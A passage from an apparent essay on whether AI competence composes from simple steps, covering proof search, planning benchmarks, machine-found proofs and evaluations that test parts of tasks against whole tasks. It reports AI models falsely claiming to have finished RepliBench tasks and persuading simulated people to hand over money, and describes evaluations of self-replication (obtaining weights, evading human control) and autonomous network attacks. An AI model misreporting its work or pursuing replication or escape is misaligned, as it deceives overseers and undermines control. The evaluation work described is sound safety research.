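MAKER could vote on each move in the Tower of Hanoi because every position had one right move and the prompt contained a method for finding it. In most problems, many steps are valid at each point and the solver has to choose among them. In Beth's problem, a model could write 4 + 16 = 20, then 20 × 2 = 40, and continue like this for a thousand lines without a mistake, but never calculate how many cookies each person gets.

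Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and there are ten valid options at each point. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of valid steps. If only one of them is the proof, a computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. A solver that chose at random among the valid options would almost certainly fail to find the proof, even though every step it took was valid.

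The formula pⁿ still applies if p is the chance of choosing the useful step rather than of doing a step correctly. A solver that chooses well half the time completes the twenty steps about once in a million attempts. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Choosing steps is therefore a separate skill, which a system could lack even if it did every elementary step perfectly. In Turing's choice machines, an outside operator makes this choice.

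The figure of 10²⁰ is only a rough guide. A theorem may have many proofs, and a solver can often do the same steps in a different order, so more than one sequence may work. But ten options per step is a low estimate for mathematics. The equation x = y implies xz = yz for every number z, so it already allows infinitely many valid next steps.

### Valid but misleading steps

Saparov and He (2022) separated invalid steps from badly chosen ones in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They generated short logic problems, mostly about invented categories such as "wumpus", so that a model could not rely on what it knew about the world. In one example with real categories, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The model must decide whether Fae is herbivorous. After "Fae is a carnivore", it can write "Fae is not herbivorous" and finish. It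 can also write "Fae is a mammal", which is just as valid but leads away from the goal.

The sentences were so simple that a program could translate each line of the model's reasoning back into logic. The program then checked whether the line followed from earlier ones and whether it belonged to the proof. Saparov and He ran these tests in September 2022 on several versions of GPT-3, and only the newest large version, InstructGPT, did better than chance. On invented worlds with five-step proofs, the hardest in the study, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid. When a proof failed, it far more often first went wrong with a valid but misleading step than with an invalid one. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one, so the larger model had become good at making single deductions before it became good at choosing them.

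A misleading step doesn't prevent a correct proof, because "Fae is a carnivore" is still true after the model has written "Fae is a mammal", and the model can return to it. InstructGPT sometimes did, but it was less likely to return the longer it had followed the wrong line of reasoning. Its results were much better when the categories matched the real world, and they didn't get worse as proofs grew from three steps to five. Knowledge can apparently replace some of the search, because a model that already contains the fact that cats are not herbivorous has little need to explore what else is true of mammals.

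This was the first clean evidence that language models could make valid steps without choosing useful ones, but the problems used a single rule of deduction and no proof was longer than five steps. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, October 2025), co-written by Saparov, tested models trained to reason on a harder version. The models had to give only the next step of a proof, and the researchers controlled how far ahead a model had to look to find it. If one option reaches the goal after 20 steps and the other ends somewhere else after 20, the first few steps don't show which to take.

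DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96% and 99% on an older test that required looking less than two steps ahead on average, but they began to fail when they had to look about 16 to 32 steps ahead. Their accuracy then settled near 50% with two options and near 25% with four, as expected from guessing. The full o3 model was also close to chance at 300 and 512 steps, the only distances the researchers could afford to test.

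R1's written reasoning suggests why. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 failed attempts at a version of the task that requires finding a path through a list of connections. In each, R1 wrongly answered that there was no path. It had overlooked a listed connection in 15 of them and missed one of the branches at the start in the other 5. It then consistently followed the wrong branch. R1 apparently knew how to search but made a slip while searching. Following two branches for 32 steps means looking up about 64 facts, and a model with a 99% chance of getting each one right has only a 53% chance of getting them all right. Searching for the right step takes a long chain of steps itself, so it can fail in the same way as any other chain.

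### Reasoning that wanders

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, worked out what such slips do to a search. Imagine a tree of choices with d levels and m solutions at the ends of its branches. If q is the chance that the solver does not overlook a branch it needs, their formula for the chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ.

For q = 0.95, it gives the following results.

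| Levels in the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 6% |

The right-hand column shows how a careless searcher can score very well on a test. Overlooking a branch hardly matters when the problems are shallow and have several solutions, but success falls quickly as the problems get deeper. The formula slightly overestimates success because it treats the solutions as if each had its own path. In a real tree they share the early branches, so a searcher that overlooks one of those may lose several solutions at once.

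In May 2025, Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. All six missed a growing share as the number of orderings increased. The researchers also collected examples of wandering in other tasks, including the 24 game, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19. A solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). The model's arithmetic was correct each time, so checking each step on its own would have found no error.

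### Puzzles with only legal moves

If a puzzle offers only legal moves, the solver can fail only by choosing badly. In the 8-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame with one gap until the numbers are in order, which can always be done in 31 moves or fewer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, November 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the stronger GPT-5-Thinking on 50 random puzzles, without letting them write code. When the models had to write out a complete solution, GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles. It solved 68% when given hints and up to three more attempts, each continuing from the last valid position.

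Many of the failures were illegal moves, so the researchers listed the legal ones. The model picked a move, a program carried it out, and the model picked again, up to 50 times. None of the four models solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking game ended because the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving until it reached the limit, but on average its 47 or so moves reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six squares.

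This result is less damning than it sounds, because the set-up also made planning harder. Each call showed the model the current position and the previous move but none of the earlier positions, so it could not tell when it was about to repeat one. It also could not carry a plan from one call to the next. MAKER's calls contained just as little history, but they included a method that didn't require any more. GPT-5-Thinking did better when it had to track the tiles itself, probably because it could then keep a whole plan in a single text.

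A short program can solve any 8-puzzle by search. Every position has at least two legal moves, so there are more than two billion sequences of 31 moves, but together they reach only 181,440 different positions. A program that records the positions it has visited never needs to visit one twice. Hardly any open problem in mathematics has so few positions to search.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) did give models their full history. The model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another within 30 clicks, and at each step it sees up to 50 links and every page it has visited so far. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in the easy games and seven or eight in the hard ones.

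| Model | Easy games won | Hard games won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 | 95% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 7% |

With 50 links on every page, there would be about 780 billion different seven-click sequences. Many of them may reach the target, and on pages with more than 50 links the benchmark shows only those nearest to the target. Even so, a model that wins 29% of these games must be fairly good at choosing links that lead toward the target. In the games the researchers read closely, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually headed first for a broad topic with many links, as people often do.

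The models were worse at changing course. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of the hard games and won only a tenth of those, while it won every hard game in which it did not revisit one. In nearly all the loops that Ziomek and colleagues examined, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was going in circles, but it often continued anyway. Loops may be a symptom more than a cause, since a player with no idea where to go next is likely to go back. But a model that detects it is stuck and does not try something else lacks a seemingly simple part of search.

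None of these tests includes the models of late 2026, so the scores may already be out of date. Gemini 3.1 won 29% of the hard games, up from 15% for Gemini 2.5.

### Building the choice out of simple steps

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that models fail at long tasks because they choose whichever step looks best now. For example, one move might earn 5 points with no more to follow, while another earns 1 point and makes 100 points available on the next move. An agent that looks only at the immediate score takes the 5 points. Keeping the three highest-scoring moves open instead of one does not help if three moves are decoys like this one. Looking one move further does help, and Wang and colleagues proved that for some problems this turns certain failure into the best possible result. However, an agent that looks one move further would still fail if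 the 100 points became available a move later.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, on questions it could answer by following links through a database. Choosing one step at a time worked much worse as the required path got longer, and keeping more candidate paths helped only a little. The different strategies did equally well when the first step was forced to be correct, and all failed when it was forced to be misleading. Another procedure tries out possible continuations, scores where they end, uses those scores to choose a single next step, and then repeats from there. With this procedure, Llama 3.1 8B often did better than GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

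Each part of the procedure is simple, so this is good evidence that composition can improve the choice of steps as well as their execution. The paper's general claim that reasoning is not planning seems too strong, because a model that writes out several alternatives before it picks one is looking ahead. The experiment also relied on knowing where each move led and having a usable score for the result. In mathematics, a program can check whether a step is valid and whether a proof is complete, but nobody has a reliable score for how close an unfinished proof is to its goal.

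A good intermediate result can make up for much of this. If the solver knows a statement halfway through the twenty-step proof, it can search for two ten-step proofs instead. That leaves 2 × 10¹⁰ sequences to check instead of 10²⁰, which would take the computer that checks a billion per second 20 seconds instead of 3,200 years. But the number of possible intermediate statements is also unlimited, and a search for the proof of a false one never succeeds. This illustrates Leibniz's complaint against Descartes that dividing a problem helps greatly only if one knows where to divide it.

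In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system around this division of labour. They had found that leading models, working alone, gave up their plans too easily. A model would meet a difficult step, switch strategies, and meet another difficult step, which they call "a random walk through proof space". Models also tended to explain easy steps at length and skip the hard one with a phrase like "clearly, X holds".

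For harder problems, QED has one agent write a plan of intermediate statements, another write the proof, and others check it. When a check fails, another agent decides what kind of failure it was. If the plan is sound but the proof contains a mistake, the system tries the same plan again. If the plan has a gap, the system revises it, and if the whole approach looks wrong, the system starts over. The models in the Wikipedia game handled this decision badly.

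An and colleagues collected 18 unsolved research problems from mathematicians, and QED solved 5 of them without human guidance. Experts judged three of the five solutions comparable to work that specialist journals commonly publish. Many of the other 13 problems were long-standing ones that mathematicians regard as very difficult. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and the checking agents accepted 17, all of which the experts also accepted. QED clearly relied heavily on trial and checking here, since it discarded about 12 of every 13 candidates. But checking would not have helped if none of the 214 had been right.

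### Machine-found proofs of open problems

The best case for composition comes from mathematics that no one had been able to do before. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against a small set of logical rules. Any proof it accepts consists of elementary valid steps, whoever found it. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs of several famous conjectures, which shows that simple steps can reach those results.

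Lean checks only that the steps are valid, though. It accepts true statements that contribute nothing to the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions unused Lean code as one of the trivial faults that people cite to dismiss these proofs. To learn how the systems chose their steps, we have to look at how they found particular proofs.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the **Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture** in 2009. Suppose a quantum computer looks at a long string of bits T times, then answers a yes-or-no question about it. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture was that, unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. If so, an ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings by repeatedly working out which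 unread bit has the most influence and reading it. A quantum computer therefore wouldn't be able to answer such questions on random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day and later improved the result twice. The announcement gives no figures for the number of attempts or the computing power, but it names earlier work that the proof builds on, including ideas by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang and by David Reimer. Four researchers at Stanford, who had settled a special case in August, told PSI that the proof draws on and extends several lines of work, and that "everything is brought together in a rather magical way".

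That sounds like composing known techniques, where the difficulty is knowing which ones to combine and how to extend them. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large set of results OpenAI had published in October, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If it had, a strong model with plenty of computing power was not always enough. He doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed and how much came from the model itself.

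**Minimum spanning trees.** Suppose each connection in a network has a weight, such as its length. A minimum spanning tree is the set of connections with the lowest total weight that joins every point. A solver can find one by repeatedly adding the lowest-weight connection that doesn't close a loop. This is a rare problem in which the step that looks best is always safe. The open question was how fast a computer could solve it. The running time of the best earlier method without random choices grew very slightly faster than the size of the network.

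In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which removes that last bit. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas with minimal human intervention, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified them. They ran the model at its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings, but we can infer little from this about how many approaches it tried and abandoned. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem. Researchers had known for decades how to build a tree correctly step by step, but had not found the steps that lead to the faster method.

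**Permanents and determinants.** The determinant of a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. In the 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no similarly short way exists to calculate the permanent with additions and multiplications, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic published a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published another later that day.

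From what he had understood a day later, Aaronson thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Both begin with a difficult kind of compression and end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method for constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, Ketan Mulmuley's ambitious research programme on a closely related question. Diagonalisation had been available for as long as the problem had existed. The compression may be the new idea, or it may also turn out to have familiar parts.

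It is too early to say with confidence how original these proofs are. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, assumes that the wave of solutions from the AI companies is correct but expects that understanding them may take years. The published cases are also the successes. QED's record of 5 in 18 gives a better idea of how often such a search fails, but its problems were mostly less famous and its models were older.

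### Search or a sense of direction

One explanation of these proofs is that selecting good steps is itself a series of simple steps, in which the system tries something, checks it, and goes back if it fails. Without any further skill, though, this process can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Twenty steps with ten options each give 10²⁰ possible sequences. A system that checked a million sequences per second, far faster than a language model can write them, would get through about 2.6 × 10¹¹ in three days, or about one in 400 million.

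For a proof of twenty steps, the same search could try every remaining sequence if the system first discarded the least promising options and kept fewer than four at each step. Even a fairly weak ability to tell which options are promising is enough for that. For a proof of 200 steps with no intermediate results to aim for, the system could consider an average of only 1.14 options per step, so it would have to choose correctly almost every time. Formal proofs of major theorems are usually much longer than that, so the systems can't have found them by blind search.

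A learned sense of direction must therefore have ruled out most of the possible steps and intermediate results. This sense is itself composed of simple steps, since a neural network only does elementary arithmetic, but so is everything else a network does, including its mistakes. Its being composed of simple steps therefore doesn't explain why one model chooses well and another badly. A useful explanation would break the judgement into smaller judgements that someone could describe and test.

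There are some signs that simple rules can guide the choice of steps. In the Wikipedia game, "head for a broad topic" and "stop if you have been on this page before" each take one sentence to state. But models that followed the first rule still lost most of the hard games. Ziomek and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, by rewarding it for picking the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% in easy games, but only from 1.3% to 4.6% in games of medium difficulty, and it never won a hard one. Training on single choices seems to have taught it to find its way only when the target was a short distance away. A larger model, or training on whole games, might have done better.

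Researchers could measure the two contributions separately by running PSI's system with a weaker model and a hundred times as many attempts, and by running the original model without the system. If the weaker model eventually found the proof, trying and checking could replace much of the stronger model's judgement, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B when Wang and colleagues gave it a reliable score to guide its search. If it never did, the weaker model would lack something that more steps do not supply.

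## What do tests of the parts reveal about the whole?

Some abilities are too dangerous, slow or expensive to test directly. For example, an evaluator can't safely let an AI system try to spread copies of itself across the internet, but can test parts of that task in a sealed environment. The prediction claim, that knowing the parts lets one predict the whole, matters in practice because a company or government may rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

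Evaluators usually conclude more when a model fails a test of one part than when it passes, because a model can have every part of an ability and still lack the whole. A model that can't divide probably won't solve Beth's problem, but one that can do every calculation in it may still get the answer wrong.

### Testing for self-replication in pieces

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) applies this reasoning to autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to make copies of itself that can spread across the internet. Its designers worked backwards from that outcome with a version of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a breakdown to the faults that could cause it. They identified four capabilities that a model would need:

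- obtaining its own weights, the parameters that define it
- running a copy of itself on new computers
- getting the money or computing power to run more copies
- keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control

Twenty families of tasks test pieces of these capabilities, from signing up for a cloud computing account to setting up copies on a network of machines. (The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a figure caption.)

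AISI tested seven models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on the hardest versions of only 9. Models did well when a task had a clear interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They had trouble setting up copies that would keep running, and all of them failed a simple identity check.

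AISI concluded that models which can't do all these tasks "likely can't autonomously replicate", but it explicitly did not claim that a model which passed every task could replicate.

The scoring fits this cautious position. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 6.7% of attempts has a pass@10 of 50%, meaning a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that scores below 50% is therefore very unreliable at the task. But a model with a 6.7% success rate at each of four tasks would complete all four on the first try about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could try each task up to ten times, its chance would be about 6%. The same component scores are compatible with both figures, so they are a poor guide to success on the whole task.

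### How far the parts limit the whole

Suppose a job has five necessary parts, and a system gets each part right in 90 of 100 attempts at the whole job. If the failures always occur in the same attempts, the system completes the job 90% of the time. If no two failures occur in the same attempt, 50 attempts fail and the success rate is 50%. If the failures are independent, the expected success rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

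In general, the success rate for the whole can't be higher than that of the weakest part. It also can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the parts' failure rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 1).

| Parts | Lowest possible | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| Ten at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| Thirty-two at 99% | 68% | 72% | 99% |
| Four at 90% and one at 5% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

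When a task requires every part, a part that succeeds only 5% of the time limits success on the whole task to 5% or less, however good the other parts are. But if all ten parts are fairly good, the success rate on the whole task could still be almost anything.

Even these limits hold only if the whole task needs every part, the system gets one try at each, and the rates measured on the parts also apply during the whole task. A model that can't divide could still solve Beth's problem by counting how many times it can subtract 16 from 96. The identity check in RepliBench blocks only one way of getting resources. AISI thought failing it would be a significant barrier to using the traditional financial system without human help, but the models handled cryptocurrency well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

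Retries can also raise the whole's success rate above its supposed maximum. If a system notices its failures and can repeat each part once, the success rate of each of five parts rises from 90% to 99%, and that of the whole rises from 59% to 95%. Ten tries raise a part's success rate from 5% to 40%. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that a failed try does no lasting damage.

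Finally, a model may perform a skill better or worse within a larger task than in isolation. Qwen3-8B almost completely failed when it had to use its three chess skills in sequence. An evaluator who had tested only the separate skills would have greatly overestimated the model's minimum performance on the combined task.

### An attack in 32 steps

Computer security allows an unusually good comparison of the parts with the whole, because AISI tests models on both isolated skills and long simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) covers both kinds of test for Anthropic's model. In an isolated challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

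The long test, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all 10 attempts, it finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three successful attempts finished all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18.

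No one could have predicted this result from the isolated challenges. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert challenge, with a 73% success rate, the model would complete all of them about once in 24,000 attempts. The actual rate was 3 in 10, so most of the steps must have been much easier, or the model must have recovered from many failed tries. A score on isolated challenges can serve as the success rate per step only if the challenges match the steps.

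The steps also take different amounts of time, so the share of steps a model completes can overstate how much of the work it has done. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, estimates that a human would need 14 hours for the exercise instead of 20. Its best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%).

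The number of steps a model completes depends heavily on its token budget. In the same study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the smaller budget, and the April evaluation reports 16 with the larger one. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that several steps were beyond the model. Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million.

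In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, since 3 successes in only 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

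The earlier version failed at Cooling Tower after getting stuck in sections that involved ordinary office computing. It may never have had the chance to try attacking the industrial systems, so, as AISI pointed out, the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at this.

The difference between performance on isolated tasks and on the whole is clearest in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI tested it on six isolated tasks, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt with no token limit. Yet it completed the long exercise The Last Ones only 3 times in 10. The isolated tasks were too easy to measure the model's time horizon reliably. They also cover only some of the skills that an attack requires, so GPT-5.5 may have lacked one of the other skills rather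 than the ability to combine them.

### Similar parts and different wholes

Two models with the same scores on the parts of a task can perform differently on the full task. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, whose parameters anyone can download, with older Anthropic models.

| Model | Isolated tasks | The Last Ones |
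|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the isolated tasks. In the exercise, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Both Chinese models did worse in the full exercise than their scores on the isolated tasks would suggest, which fits the idea that carrying out a long plan is a separate ability. AISI considers the comparison fairly weak evidence because it includes many isolated tasks but only a few long exercises. AISI also notes that a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

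*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate some of these cases. In its main task, a model had to discover a piece of information, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the information. Checkpoints (recorded stages of the task) showed that in many failed runs Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had never found the information, although its final scores suggested that it had trouble remembering it. When it did find the information, it usually finished the task.

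To check this diagnosis, the researchers gave the model a hint that could help only with finding the information. The model then found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when it received an irrelevant message of the same length. This test provides much stronger evidence than guessing the cause from records of failed runs. However, when Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. Even a well-tested explanation of which part is missing may therefore apply only to the model on which it was tested.

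### A network without a planned route

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through the network, so they could list its 32 steps and count how many a model completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted route. The attack therefore had no predefined steps that anyone could have tested separately.

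*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's usual safeguards against such use were switched off. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but they show that the model can do the whole task as AISI had set it up.

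Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error in AISI's test gave the models more internal access at the start than planned, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore largely skipped the step of getting into the network. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how models do when they start outside the network and when they start with a foothold. Evaluators may need to divide even an end-to-end test into parts to know what it has measured.

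### Predicting the height of a tower

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used a model's scores on the parts of a larger task to calculate how well it should do on the whole, then measured how far it fell short. The study, led by researchers at Google DeepMind, gave eight models three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The simplest task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

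The researchers first gave each model the measuring job on its own and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. Each simulation took the true heights, added errors drawn from the record, and chose the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average true height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as well during the task as it did alone. The score for the model is

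(actual height − height of a random tower) / (predicted height − height of a random tower).

If random towers average 15 centimetres, the predicted average is 17 and the model's towers average 16.5, the score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the prediction for it is also low.

Most models scored below 1. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one attempt at building two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 centimetres, though no block in the experiment was taller than that.

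The shortfall varied by part and by model, so an evaluator couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every component score. In a task that required planning and building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built about as well as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the other models at the larger task.

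The prediction from the parts was usually too high. Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness, meaning that the models didn't fully use their abilities to reach a given goal. They found that the longer text didn't explain it, and that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to do the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. They acknowledge that training a model to keep its answers short could cause the same shortfall.

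These results come from a single toy environment and models that are now old. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the sizes of these shortfalls are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Skills that work better in context

A model can also perform a step better within a full task than on its own. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models by having them control a simulated robot in a kitchen. In each of the ten tasks, the robot had to find something out to finish, such as which drawer held an object or what was written on the bottom of a mug. Gemini 4 Argon completed 23.8% of its 500 attempts and GPT-6 Astra 23.2%.

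The researchers then tested three of the models on single skills, with 20 scenes per skill, and supplied any information the robot would normally have had to discover. The table compares these results with those for the same skills during full tasks.

| Skill | Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer or cabinet | Alone | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| | In a full task | 90% | 78% | 75% |
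| Taking an object out of it | Alone | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| | In a full task | 79% | 94% | 81% |
| Opening an unfamiliar container | Alone, with instructions | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| | In a full task, without instructions | 70% | 45% | 78% |

GPT-6 Astra opened drawers 90% of the time in the full tasks, so it would have been wrong to infer from its success in only half of the isolated tests that it could complete at most half of the tasks that required opening a drawer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had become used to the robot's controls by the time they reached a drawer, whereas each isolated test started from scratch. In support of this, all three models needed fewer decisions per successful opening in the full tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 22 to 10.

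Another possible explanation is that the models tended to avoid awkward drawers. This would raise their success rates on full tasks, which count only the drawers and objects that a model tried to open or take out. With 20 scenes per skill, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance, such as Opus 5.5's rise from 60% to 78%, but GPT-6 Astra's rise from 50% to 90% is hard to attribute to chance.

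The unfamiliar containers show the opposite effect. The models rarely failed when the instructions explained how a container opened, but Opus 5.5's success rate halved when it had to find out by trying. The isolated test had measured whether the models could carry out the movement, while the full task also required them to work out which movement to make.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time across the isolated tests and Opus 5.5 81%, but they completed only 23% and 14% of the full tasks, respectively. The gap seems to be mainly due to evidence the models never gathered and wrong decisions, which together accounted for 64% to 72% of the failures, depending on the model. Only about a fifth of the failures came from failed movements. Often a drawer appeared in the robot's camera images five or more times and the model never opened it. The isolated tests did not cover whether a model could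 judge when it had searched enough.

GPT-6 Astra opened 90% of the drawers it tried, took out 79% of the objects it tried to grasp, and put 95% of objects in the right place when that step was tested in isolation. If failures were independent, it should complete a task that requires three objects, each in a different drawer, about 31% of the time. It completed none of its 50 attempts at the benchmark's Search Room task, which requires finding a set of objects around the kitchen. This result is within the limits given earlier, because nine steps with these success rates allow an overall success rate anywhere from 0% to 79%, but a range that wide is of little use as a prediction.

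### What an evaluator can claim

When a model fails a necessary part of a task, an evaluator can reasonably claim that it is unlikely to be able to do the whole task. This is the basis of an "inability" safety case, which argues that a system is safe because it can't do a harmful task. AISI published a template for such arguments in 2024. The evaluator has to show that every plausible way of doing the task requires the missing part, and that the model had as many tokens, tools and retries during testing as it would have in practice. The claim is also weaker if a person could help the model past that part.

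A failed test shows a lack of ability only if the model also made a real attempt. In RepliBench, some models reported that they had finished when they had done nothing, and others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Counting these cases as failures of ability would make the models seem safer than they are.

Such a claim can also go out of date quickly. The success rates of the steps multiply, so gradual improvement in each step can produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task. AISI expected models to get much better at its identity check soon because developers had improved image generation since the tests.

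If a model passes a test of every part, the evaluator can conclude only that it may be able to do the whole task. To estimate the probability that it will succeed, they would need to know how often each part succeeds during the whole task and whether the failures tend to coincide. Measuring that usually requires running the whole task.

Evaluators therefore need an end-to-end test once a model passes tests of the parts, or when nobody can list the parts, as with Zero Energy. Only an end-to-end test can show how long the whole task takes and what it costs. Evaluators should also read the record of a successful run because, as AISI warns, a model may complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of using the ability being tested.

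Even an end-to-end test may cover only part of the real task. In The Last Ones, the model started with access to a network that no one was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Mythos Preview's complete runs show that it could take over a small, weakly defended network from that starting point, but not whether it could do so while a security team was trying to stop it.

A full test of self-replication in realistic conditions is much harder to build, and AISI lists it as future work. In the meantime, evaluators could test neighbouring parts together. For example, a model could start one RepliBench task with whatever it produced in the previous one, including its mistakes. This would show whether the model can carry results from one part to the next, without letting it attempt full self-replication.

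## Could enough small steps add up to general competence?

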